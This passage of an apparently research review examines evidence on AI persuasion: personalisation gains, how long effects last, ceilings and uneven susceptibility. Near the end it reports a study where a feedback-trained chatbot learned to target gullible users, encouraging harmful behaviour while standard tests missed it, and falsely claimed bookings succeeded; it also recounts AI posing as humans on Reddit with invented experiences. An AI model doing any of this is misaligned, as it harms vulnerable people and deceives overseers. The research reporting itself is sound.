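| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than general ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. On China and NATO they did significantly worse. On NATO, correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 4.7 points, so tailoring would have looked very effective in an experiment without a general message, even though the general message worked better than either.

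The researchers suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have been right about a group's average opinion but treated every member as typical, which readers could find stereotyped or off-putting. Only the first would limit a better model, since the other two are errors it might avoid.

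In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics that their result does not rule out AI making messages more persuasive by personalising them. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they expected other experiments to find an advantage for personalised messages.

Other experiments have so far mostly found little benefit from personalisation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested customised and interactive messages on controversial American issues, and neither was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *Personalized to Persuade* describes four experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion. In the first three, every participant got personalised answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. In the fourth, the researchers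 added a group without personalised answers and found no significant difference. A strategy can therefore appear often in successful conversations without causing their success.

### A gain of 0.43 points

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The researchers randomly decided which conversations would use personal data, and tried three ways of using it:

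- They put the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own written reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on persuasive conversations in which about half the examples came with personal data.
- They gave the data to the reward model that chose between drafts.

The two training methods used the rating, the reasons and nine other facts about the person: age, sex, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue was to them.

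Across all methods, personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. The gain did not exceed 1 point in any method or experiment. By comparison, telling the model to provide facts added 2.3 points.

The experiments were large enough to detect a gain this small. The standard error was 0.11 points, so the estimate is about four standard errors from zero. A typical experiment with 1,000 people per group would usually miss the gain. Many smaller studies have found no effect, some have found a loss, and a few have found a much larger gain. This is roughly the mixture of results one would expect if the true gain from tailoring is around half a point.

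The researchers interpret the small gain from tailoring as support for theories in which people respond to the same message in similar ways, which would make s small in the formula for tailoring. But the gain could also be small because successful and failed attempts at tailoring partly cancel out. Suppose a message that fits the person gains 1 point over a general one, and a message that doesn't fit loses 3.1 points, the average loss from wrong tailoring in the GPT-4 experiment above. To gain 0.43 points on average, the model would have to get the fit right about 86% of the time. If it did so less than about 76% of the time, tailored messages would be less persuasive on average than general ones.

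In nearly all these experiments, the participants supplied the personal facts themselves, but a persuader may have to infer them. With the illustration's gains and losses, a persuader whose personality predictions were right only 63% of the time would do half a point worse than one who sent everybody the general message.

### Style, heart rate and memory

Three experiments from 2026 tested kinds of personalisation that earlier experiments had not. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 British participants read about a flood barrier in a fictional city and learned that experts recommended a budget to cover its risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It gave everyone the same arguments, but for some participants it explained them with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. For some it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

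The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either analogies or warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but with both it was roughly as persuasive as the plain version. In every condition, more than half of the people who first approved the budget later rejected it.

Because the arguments never changed, the experiment tested personal framing, not whether a model can pick the right argument for someone. The framing added about 21 words per answer that were irrelevant to the budget, which the researchers suggest may have diluted the case. It may also have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them, a danger that Susser and colleagues predict in their account of manipulation.

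Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot information that people do not knowingly provide. Their 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. The chatbot received these measurements in two of each person's four conversations. Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the measurements and 2.33 when it did not.

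This could matter because a sensor might detect passing states that aren't recorded in any file. But the chatbot also received different instructions in these conversations, which required it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. In a preliminary test, judges comparing sample replies saw adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both the data and the instructions, 15.1% with the instructions alone, and 2.8% with the data alone.

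The data changed what the chatbot wrote, but the main experiment can't show whether the changes suited each person. The chatbot asked a question in 68% of its replies with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off. Asking fewer questions and making more assertions might make a chatbot more persuasive regardless of the listener's heart rate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, models became less persuasive when instructed to draw out people's views. A fairer control would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate.

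In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested longer contact with a model in a trial at Google DeepMind. The 992 participants asked the model for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and habits. Another group's model remembered the earlier conversations, and a third group's model had no personal information.

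People in all three groups felt closer to the model over time, and found it more competent and more useful. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these. It also didn't make people accept more of the model's impossible suggestions, which was the test for excessive reliance. After the first session, people with a personalised model were less inclined to follow its advice than the others, although this gap narrowed. The group with memory showed the same reluctance before there was anything to remember, so Akbulut and colleagues think the model's instructions on how to personalise may explain it.

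One result does fit the forecast. By the researchers' count, the rate at which people revealed personal information rose faster from day to day in the group whose model had memory than in the other groups, so an assistant with memory may collect more personal information than one without it. Five days of personalised contact did not by itself make people closer to the model or more dependent on it. But the trial did not measure political attitudes, or test whether a model could use the same knowledge to talk people into a view it had been told to promote.

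### The covert test on Reddit

The most realistic test was also the least ethical. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted about 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators. The AI posed as human users and sometimes made up relevant experiences, such as being a rape victim or working as a trauma counsellor.

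The researchers compared three versions of the AI. A generic version was given only the post it was answering. A personalised version was also given the author's sex, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had inferred from the author's posting history. The third was trained on comments that had succeeded on the forum, where authors publicly credit comments that change their view. According to the researchers' draft, the personalised version earned this credit about 18% of the time and the generic version about 17%. With so few comments from each version, chance alone could produce a gap several times as large.

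The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, which issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. The team then decided not to publish, so the figures come from a short draft and are much weaker evidence than a published experiment with the same result would be. Even if they are accurate, the AI's success on the forum seems to have had little to do with the inferred personal data. The post itself may have contained most of the information the AI needed, since people on this forum explain at length what they think and why.

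### Was the data too thin?

Defenders of the forecast can reply that these trials used a few crude facts, a few minutes of contact and little training. *Personalized to Persuade* summarises a version of this reply from Teeny and Matz, who argue that a message fitted to someone's age or party should work better only if that person cares about being that age or belonging to that party. They consider personality and moral values a better basis for tailoring.

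Amodei's warning about an AI that gets to know someone over years is untested. In the published trials that measured changes of opinion, no model had access to a person's chat history, purchase records or private messages. Conversations lasted about ten minutes, and no trial has followed an AI that tried to change the same person's opinions over months while remembering what had worked. The reward model chose from only 12 to 20 drafts.

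Existing results provide little evidence that more personal data would make messages more persuasive. In the GPT-4 experiment, each additional fact increased the effect by an average of 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Messages based on nine facts were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one. If the 0.13-point gain were real and stayed constant, 100 facts would add 13 points, but it is unlikely to stay constant because facts about a person overlap.

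*The Levers of Political Persuasion* also used more detailed data than the reply suggests, including what each person had just written about why they held their opinion. That explanation should be more useful for changing the opinion than a long list of the person's purchases. The first experiment used only the explanation and the initial rating, while the next two also used the nine further facts. In weighted averages of the published results, the gain was about 0.36 points in the first experiment and 0.49 in the other two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

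The gain might therefore be larger with data that nobody has tested, but the reply is not evidence that it would be. For the reply to be right, the gain would have to rise steeply beyond the range of the experiments after rising very little within it. A long chat history might produce such a rise if it records how someone responded to past attempts at persuasion, because those responses are much closer to what a persuader has to predict than any description of the person.

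### Conversation already tailors itself

A file may also add little because a chatbot that starts with no information about someone soon gets some from their replies. In the British experiments, people exchanged an average of seven turns with the model. Someone who opposes a new railway because of its cost will probably say so in the first reply, and the model can then respond to that. The "untailored" conversations were untailored only at the start, so the gain of 0.43 points measures what a file adds to the information people reveal as they talk.

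Researchers don't know how much this kind of tailoring contributes. GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from holding a conversation instead of sending a written message. If that whole gain came from adapting to the person, adaptation during the conversation would add nearly seven times as much as the file. But a conversation also holds attention for longer and has room for more claims, which could account for the whole gain. Researchers could separate these effects by showing some people the model's half of someone else's conversation on the same topic. The number of claims and the reading time would be the same, but the replies would not answer the reader's own points.

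GPT-4's written messages were no more persuasive when it had up to nine facts about the reader, while the largest study of conversations found a small gain from personal data. These results don't support the idea that what a model learns during a conversation is a good substitute for personal data. If it were, the data should help more with written messages, where the model can't learn anything from the reader. One possible explanation is that a model can check its guesses in conversation and drop the wrong ones, but can't correct a stereotype in a message it has already sent.

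This weakens the link the forecast draws between persuasive power and having large databases. A company with no file on someone could get much of the useful information by asking them. A file would still help the company decide whom to approach and how to begin.

### Does a better model gain more from the data?

If the effects of personal data and model capability multiply, the same information about a person should add more to a stronger model's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* did not report a test of this, but its tables give the gain from personal data separately for different kinds of model. The figures below are weighted averages calculated from those tables.

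| Models | Gain from personal data (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open models that the researchers trained | 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.48 | 0.22 to 0.75 |

The difference is 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.56. This isn't clear evidence of compounding, but a moderate amount is still possible. The data makes it unlikely that the developers' models gained three times as much from the file as the open models did.

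These numbers fit two of the possibilities from the model of tailoring. If the effects of capability and data add together, the file should increase persuasion by the same 0.35 points for both kinds of model. If the file's effect grows in proportion to a model's general effect, it should be about 0.47 points for the developers' models, because their effect without persuasion training was roughly a third larger (9.8 points compared with 7.3). The estimate of 0.48 is very close to the second prediction, but its interval also includes 0.35.

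Better optimisation might increase the benefit of personal data more than a better model would, though the evidence is mixed. For the two versions of Llama, personal data added about 0.9 points when a reward model used it to choose between drafts and about 0.2 points otherwise. This would be expected if personal data helps mainly by improving the choice of draft, but the interval for the difference just includes zero. For the developers' models, the gain was about 0.4 points with the reward model and 0.6 without it, perhaps because those models' drafts were too alike for the choice to matter.

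Salvi and colleagues' debates compared humans with GPT-4. The same six facts seem to have helped GPT-4 but had no measurable benefit for humans, which is some evidence that a persuader's abilities affect how much the facts help. This is little evidence about how a stronger model would compare with a weaker one, because the humans may have lacked time.

The trials also show no trend over time. Personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive in debates but not in written messages, GPT-4.5's tailored donation appeals seemed no more persuasive than its general ones, and GPT-5.4 did worse when it drew on people's backgrounds. The tasks differed too much for these results to show whether newer models use personal data better. No published trial has given several generations of models the same detailed file and compared each model's tailored arguments with its own best general ones.

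## How far can attitudes be moved, and for how long?

If people can be persuaded only so far, then beyond that limit neither more capable models nor more data about individuals would help a persuader. Before AI, the main evidence for such a limit came from elections, where campaigns spend heavily on persuasion and researchers can check whether it worked.

### Campaigns that changed hardly any votes

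*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 earlier studies of American campaigns and added nine new ones. The earlier studies covered letters, phone calls, canvassing, and television and online advertisements. In the new studies, canvassers from the group Working America asked voters at the door which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. The table gives the averages for the earlier studies.

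| Type of contact | Effect on voters' choices (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured immediately | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Ballot measures (public votes on a policy) | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

An effect of 0.13 points is about one extra vote for every 800 people contacted. The new studies also found an average effect of zero in general elections, even though the canvassers tailored the conversation to each voter's main concern. Early contact seemed to work, but the effect did not last until election day. One television campaign's effect fell from 5.4 points to −0.2, and one mail campaign's from 3.0 to −0.7.

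In Kalla and Broockman's explanation, voters have already heard the arguments by election day and kept what they wanted from them, and most then vote by the party label on the ballot. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the result, because opponents did not know which voters had been assigned to receive a message and so could not target replies at them.

These results concern choices between candidates of rival parties. Most of the AI experiments were about policies, which are closer to ballot measures, where even letters and phone calls had an effect. Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns might develop more effective messages.

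Working America found some persuadable voters by running randomised experiments early in the campaign to see which groups responded. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing them by polling, experience and intuition. The gain came from testing how people reacted, and a large file of personal data does not record those reactions.

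Political advertisements had small effects too. For *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. They randomly assigned people to watch current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 points out of 100. The 0.7-percentage-point change in voting intentions was not statistically significant.

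A small average effect could hide large effects on some people, but Coppock and colleagues found similar results for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack and positive advertisements. Their data can't rule out moderate differences between groups, or differences by characteristics they did not examine. A later field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), with online advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times, also found little effect on vote share.

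### Are people built to resist persuasion?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has an explanation for results like these. He is one of the researchers behind the idea of epistemic vigilance, which Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance*, describe as a set of mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Mercier set out the evolutionary argument:

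1. Communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both benefit from it on average.
2. If listeners were easy to mislead, listening would harm them, and they would evolve to ignore what others tell them.
3. Humans rely on communication for almost everything, so they must be good at rejecting harmful messages.

People evaluate a message by checking it against what they already know, judging its arguments and asking whether the source is competent and well-meaning. When they can't tell, they usually keep the view they had. Mercier agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that AI persuasion might therefore level off not far above the most persuasive people alive.

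Wiblin objected that evolution prepared people for a different world. People's tastes once led them to healthy food, but now lead them to crisps designed by food scientists. Mercier replied that even most overweight people eat only about 10% more calories than they need, so old instincts can work fairly well in new conditions.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) objects more specifically that people's vigilance may work as well as ever, but the signs it relies on have become less informative. Human speakers have reputations to lose, so their confidence and fluency are some evidence of whether to believe them. A language model can sound just as trustworthy without being accountable for its errors.

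In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners mostly failed to notice false claims, which supports this objection. Mercier could answer that people in ordinary life would seek confirmation from a newspaper or colleague, which the listeners had little chance to do during a 14-minute conversation.

Mercier's theory also allows for large changes of mind. In laboratory studies, people readily abandon a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, even one they feel sure of, when someone shows them a good argument. Mercier thinks that if AI improves on existing persuasion, the gain will come from personalisation. His example is the philosopher Peter Singer, who would probably persuade more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. Singer could do this through conversation, without detailed information about them beforehand.

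### Three different limits

A persuasive effect can stop growing for largely unrelated reasons, and only some of them would limit a better persuader.

The top of the rating scale limits how much attitude change a study can measure. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, however good the argument. This probably partly explains why AI's lead over humans in the contest with experts was smaller among people who already agreed more. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement (less favourable than three-quarters of participants) and 3.7 points at the 75th. The same conversation might show a larger effect on a question with more room at the top, such as how much tax someone would pay for the policy.

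Another limit is resistance from identity and existing knowledge, as when a party label settles someone's vote. In these cases a rating has room to move, but arguments don't move it. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. About half of the opponents who talked to AI therefore did not change sides, though some may have moved part of the way. AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

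The third limit is decay. A conversation may change someone's attitude a lot and have almost no effect left a few months later. Kalla and Broockman found decay followed by resistance. Campaign contact seemed to work for a while in the spring or summer, then hardly worked at all in the autumn.

### Beliefs that were supposed to be fixed

Conspiracy beliefs were a standard example of attitudes that resist change. According to influential theories, these beliefs meet psychological needs, so contrary evidence should do little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the evidence was not convincing enough or did not address each believer's reasons.

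Costello and colleagues had 2,190 believers talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they endorsed, and the model argued against it with evidence. Their belief in it fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Dollman (2025) notes in *Debunkbot Analysis* that participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed.

The journal Science has since attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the public dataset had problems and that the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the manuscript described. The researchers found the inconsistencies and say a reanalysis upholds their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The exact figures are less certain than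 they first seemed, but the paper has not been retracted.

A 20% fall leaves most believers on the believing side. Someone who started at 80 out of 100, for example, would end at 64. The beliefs may also have been less fixed than theorists thought. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2024) quotes an expert who mentions a seven-month study of Australians and New Zealanders in which some people drifted in and out of believing conspiracy theories.

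This result is consistent with Mercier's theory, because the model had good arguments. An AI that was equally good at spreading conspiracy theories would be harder for the theory to explain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Costello and others in which language models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

Conversations with AI also shifted voters' preferences between candidates, which campaigns had hardly changed. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe it in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.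 The model had instructions to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to the political preferences each person had stated.

The effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. Scaling Laws' *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an interview with David Rand, one of the researchers, reports a change of 3 to 10 points among voters who favoured the other candidate. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning alone did not prevent the effect. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, concluded that the models in this research and in the experiments on British policies were effectively, "although not extraordinarily", persuasive.

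These results are more compatible with Kalla and Broockman's than they seem. Lin and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part in a study and read several messages, and the 3 to 10 points are changes in stated preference, not in votes cast. The television and mail campaigns that Kalla and Broockman describe also had effects of 3 to 5 points when researchers measured them immediately. AI may have increased the immediate effect without changing the effect that remains on election day.

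### What is left after weeks and months

Four follow-ups have measured how long the effects of conversations with AI last.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the original effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | More than 1 month | About a third |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
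| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The first row comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and the second from a researcher's summary of Lin and colleagues' paper. The last two rows describe the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their contest with experts, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again. Among these people, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero.

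AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, but the data does not show that its effects fade more slowly. The interval for the human effect allows for people having kept as much as a quarter of it. The data does count against the worry that AI's rapid messages change minds only superficially, because psychologists expect opinions that people form without much thought to fade faster, and AI's effects did not.

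About four and a half months after talking to AI or a professional canvasser, people received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. By then, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers registered their plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. It is still the only test of whether AI's effect on behaviour lasts for months.

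Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed weaker because believers seldom come across new arguments for their theory, while news and conversations keep moving political opinions back to where they were. This is a guess, and the experiments differed in other ways.

The political results do not fit a constant rate of decay. If 39% of an effect were left after one month and it kept shrinking at that rate, less than 0.01% would be left after ten. In the follow-up, 14% was left. Different models and policies could explain some of the gap, but it is more likely that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. People's answers straight after a conversation may also exaggerate how far their attitudes have moved, in which case some of the early loss is not forgetting.

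Any benefit from personal data would presumably fade too. If the 0.43-point gain it added in the British experiments shrank to 14% of its original size, 0.06 points would be left, too little for any of these experiments to detect.

### Would repeated conversations add up?

Amodei warns about an AI that stays in touch with someone for years, so how much each effect fades between conversations matters as much as its initial size. In the second section, we calculated that 20 conversations, each adding 0.46 points through tailoring, would add about 9 points if nothing wore off. If the effects do fade, the total depends on how often the conversations take place.

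If each conversation adds e points and a share k of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total just after each conversation approaches e + ek + ek² + … = e / (1 − k). The table applies this formula to a gain of 0.46 points, assuming that 39% of an effect survives a month.

| Time between conversations | Share surviving until the next (k) | Limit of the total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
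| 1 month | 39% | 0.75 |
| 1 week | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1 day | 97% | 15 |

An assistant that someone talks to every day could therefore build up a large effect from a very small advantage, while a campaign that contacts people once a month could not. But the calculation assumes that the hundredth conversation adds as much as the first, which can't be true for large effects. At 12.9 points per conversation, the formula gives a limit of more than 400 points for daily contact, even though the scale ends at 100.

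If a small part of each effect is permanent, repeated conversations could add up to a large change. If each of 20 conversations on the same subject permanently added the 1.9 points left after the contest with experts, the total would be 38 points, however far apart the conversations were. Later conversations would probably add less, because the listener would already have heard the best arguments, but they could add more if the listener came to trust the AI.

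No published experiment has settled this. Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research. Many of their participants had several conversations, but each one within a study was about a different policy.

The nearest evidence comes from slow changes in society. Mercier points out that many people in Western countries have changed their minds and come to support gay marriage over the past 40 years, so younger generations replacing older ones explains only part of the change. He thinks years of conversation with family, friends and colleagues probably contributed, but says researchers don't really know. He also mentions an experiment in which a single 20-minute doorstep conversation about transgender rights had a small but detectable effect.

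### From "nobody has" to "nothing can"

The largest effect that the most skilled and motivated people have achieved is not necessarily the limit of how far listeners can be moved. In the contest with experts, the best of 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, but AI moved similar listeners by 13.9 points on the same policies.

The apparent limit of about 10 points came mainly from how much a person can write in 14 minutes and had little to do with listeners' resistance, since AI lost its lead when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a human debater. Past attempts reveal a ceiling only if they included everything that might have worked, and no human had tried making 37 factual claims in a short text conversation.

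The minimal effects of campaigns are even weaker evidence of a general ceiling on persuasion. They show only that short advertisements and brief doorstep conversations rarely get people to switch their vote to another party. AI's lead over people doesn't rule out a ceiling either. A result of 13.9 points is compatible with Mercier's view that AI will end up not far above the best human persuaders, because he did not say how far that is.

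If there is a ceiling, AI's effect would level off as the number of claims increases, even while ratings still have room to rise. Between 12 and 37 claims per conversation, the effect grew by 4.2 points, or about 3.7 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the number of claims. If that trend continued, tripling the number again would add about 4.1 points (3.7 × ln 3), whereas at a ceiling it would add almost nothing. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group and the adjustment for earlier ratings described in the first section could easily distinguish these results, though people would need longer conversations to read that many claims.

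To show a limit on how far listeners' attitudes can move, the effects of several very different persuaders, such as rival models and people working with AI, would have to level off at about the same point. A new persuader would also have to fail to move the people the others had left unmoved. A plateau from one persuader would not be enough, because that persuader might have run out of good arguments while listeners were still willing to change. If the effect rose again when the question was worded differently, the limit was in the rating scale.

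In the existing data on conversations, persuasive effects kept rising with the number of claims, and with the computing power used in training across the whole range of models, although each further point took a larger increase than the last. The lasting effect could have a lower ceiling. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of conversations as well as their content, and question the same people again several months after the last one.

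## Are effects spread evenly or concentrated among susceptible people?

The persuasive effects described so far are averages. An average of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that one person in a hundred moved by 100 points while the others didn't move. The second possibility is much more alarming for anyone worried about what AI could do to an individual.

Comparing each person's ratings before and after a conversation can't show whether effects are spread evenly or concentrated among susceptible people, because people's answers vary even when nobody tries to persuade them. In the first section's example, ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, and the earlier and later ratings had a correlation of 0.8. Individual changes in the control group would have a standard deviation of 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 15.8 points, so about one person in ten would raise their rating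 by 20 points or more without any persuasion. People who start with an extreme rating also tend to give a second rating closer to the average. If the average is 50, people who first answer 10 will typically answer about 18 the second time.

Researchers can instead compare the average effect in different subgroups, such as young and old people. This works only if they have measured the characteristic that distinguishes susceptible people. If the one in a hundred who can be persuaded are equally common among young and old, both groups will show an average effect of 1 point.

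Researchers can also test whether persuasion changes how widely people's results vary. But comparing the spread of final ratings can completely miss large effects on a few people. On a scale from 0 to 100, only someone who starts at 0 can rise by 100 points. If the average is 50, that person starts 50 points below it and finishes about 50 points above it, so the spread hardly changes.

The spread of individual changes is more informative. If one person in a hundred moved by 100 points, the standard deviation of the changes would rise from 15.8 to about 18.7, which an experiment with 1,000 people per group should detect. If one person in twenty moved by 20 points, the average change would also be 1 point, but the standard deviation would rise only to about 16.4. An experiment of that size would usually miss this smaller increase.

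### Different groups move in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock makes the best-known case that persuasion affects people evenly. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), he argues that facts and arguments move different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, even when the groups strongly disagree to begin with. For example, an argument for immigration makes both supporters and opponents of immigration slightly more favourable to it. The typical effect of an article or video is about 5 percentage points.

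One of Coppock's examples is an experiment with a 1,000-word newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed replacing American income tax rates with a single rate of 14.5%. Some people read the article and others did not, and everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7.

| Participants | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | 1.13 | 0.54 |
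| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Coppock calls the differences between the parties mild, and stresses that both moved towards the article's position. This is good evidence against the idea that unwelcome arguments backfire. Coppock also cites Porter and Wood, who tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and found none that backfired.

The results are weaker evidence that everyone moves by the same amount. Among the online workers, the effect on Republicans was twice as large as the effect on Democrats, a statistically significant difference judging by the published standard errors. Coppock accepts that effects are not exactly equal, but considers such differences too small to matter politically. They could still matter to a campaign choosing its audience. If half the readers were Republicans and half Democrats, the average effect would be about 0.84 points. Sending the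 article only to Republicans would raise the average by about a third, to 1.13 points.

Coppock's claim also excludes messages about which groups support a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. An AI that knew a listener's party could therefore be more persuasive by choosing which endorsements to mention, even if the same arguments worked on everyone.

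### Where AI's lead was largest

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's advantage over expert human persuaders varied among listeners. They divided listeners in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 groups. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the two characteristics described in the previous section, out of 14 tested, clearly affected the lead. These were initial agreement with the proposal and knowledge of the issue. Initial agreement may have mattered partly because people who agreed less at first had more room to move up the scale.

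These figures measure AI's lead over human persuaders, not how much AI changes people's views. Suppose AI moves anxious people by 20 points and calm people by 10, while humans move them by 14 and 4. AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, although anxious people are far more persuadable. An even lead therefore suggests that AI can outperform humans with most kinds of people, but not that everyone is equally easy to influence.

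The experiments on attitudes included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. Repeated conversations like these could help identify unusually persuadable people. Someone whose attitude changes a lot once may have answered carelessly. Chance is a much less likely explanation if the same people consistently move further than others, on several subjects, towards whichever position the persuader defends.

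### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

Some people may be susceptible in ways that a survey on public policy would not reveal. In a simulation, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a chatbot could learn to find such people without anyone telling it to. They trained a small Llama model in repeated rounds:

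1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, played by language models, who rated its replies.
2. The researchers selected the conversations with the best and worst ratings.
3. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best ones and fewer like the worst, then started again.

In one setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, stealing or becoming violent. At first, every user rewarded encouragement. The original model had responded safely in nearly all these situations, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage the behaviour.

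The researchers then made only some users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This strategy earned the highest ratings because each group got the replies it rewarded.

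The chatbot's clues came from the users' background descriptions, which implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot and that other users were independent. The chatbot could also learn to target people by other differences in their descriptions, so the result did not depend on the word "gullible" or similar wording.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Test scores are averages, so they can miss harmful behaviour that appears with only a few people. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data.

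In another setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with software that did not work, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

No real users took part, and the researchers built the two types of user into the simulation. The results therefore show that a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to identify susceptible people if they exist and reveal their susceptibility, but not how many such people there are. The therapy chatbot mostly endorsed what users already wanted, which is easier than persuading them of something new. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train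 on user feedback. This is consistent with their findings but does not show that the training caused those cases.

### Delusions, dependence and self-harm

Evidence about real users comes from company data, medical records and people who report harm. Much of it concerns psychosis (losing touch with reality) and delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them).

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious problems in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at a wider range of harms in real chatbot conversations and distinguished conversations that could distort someone's view of reality from those that appeared to have done so.

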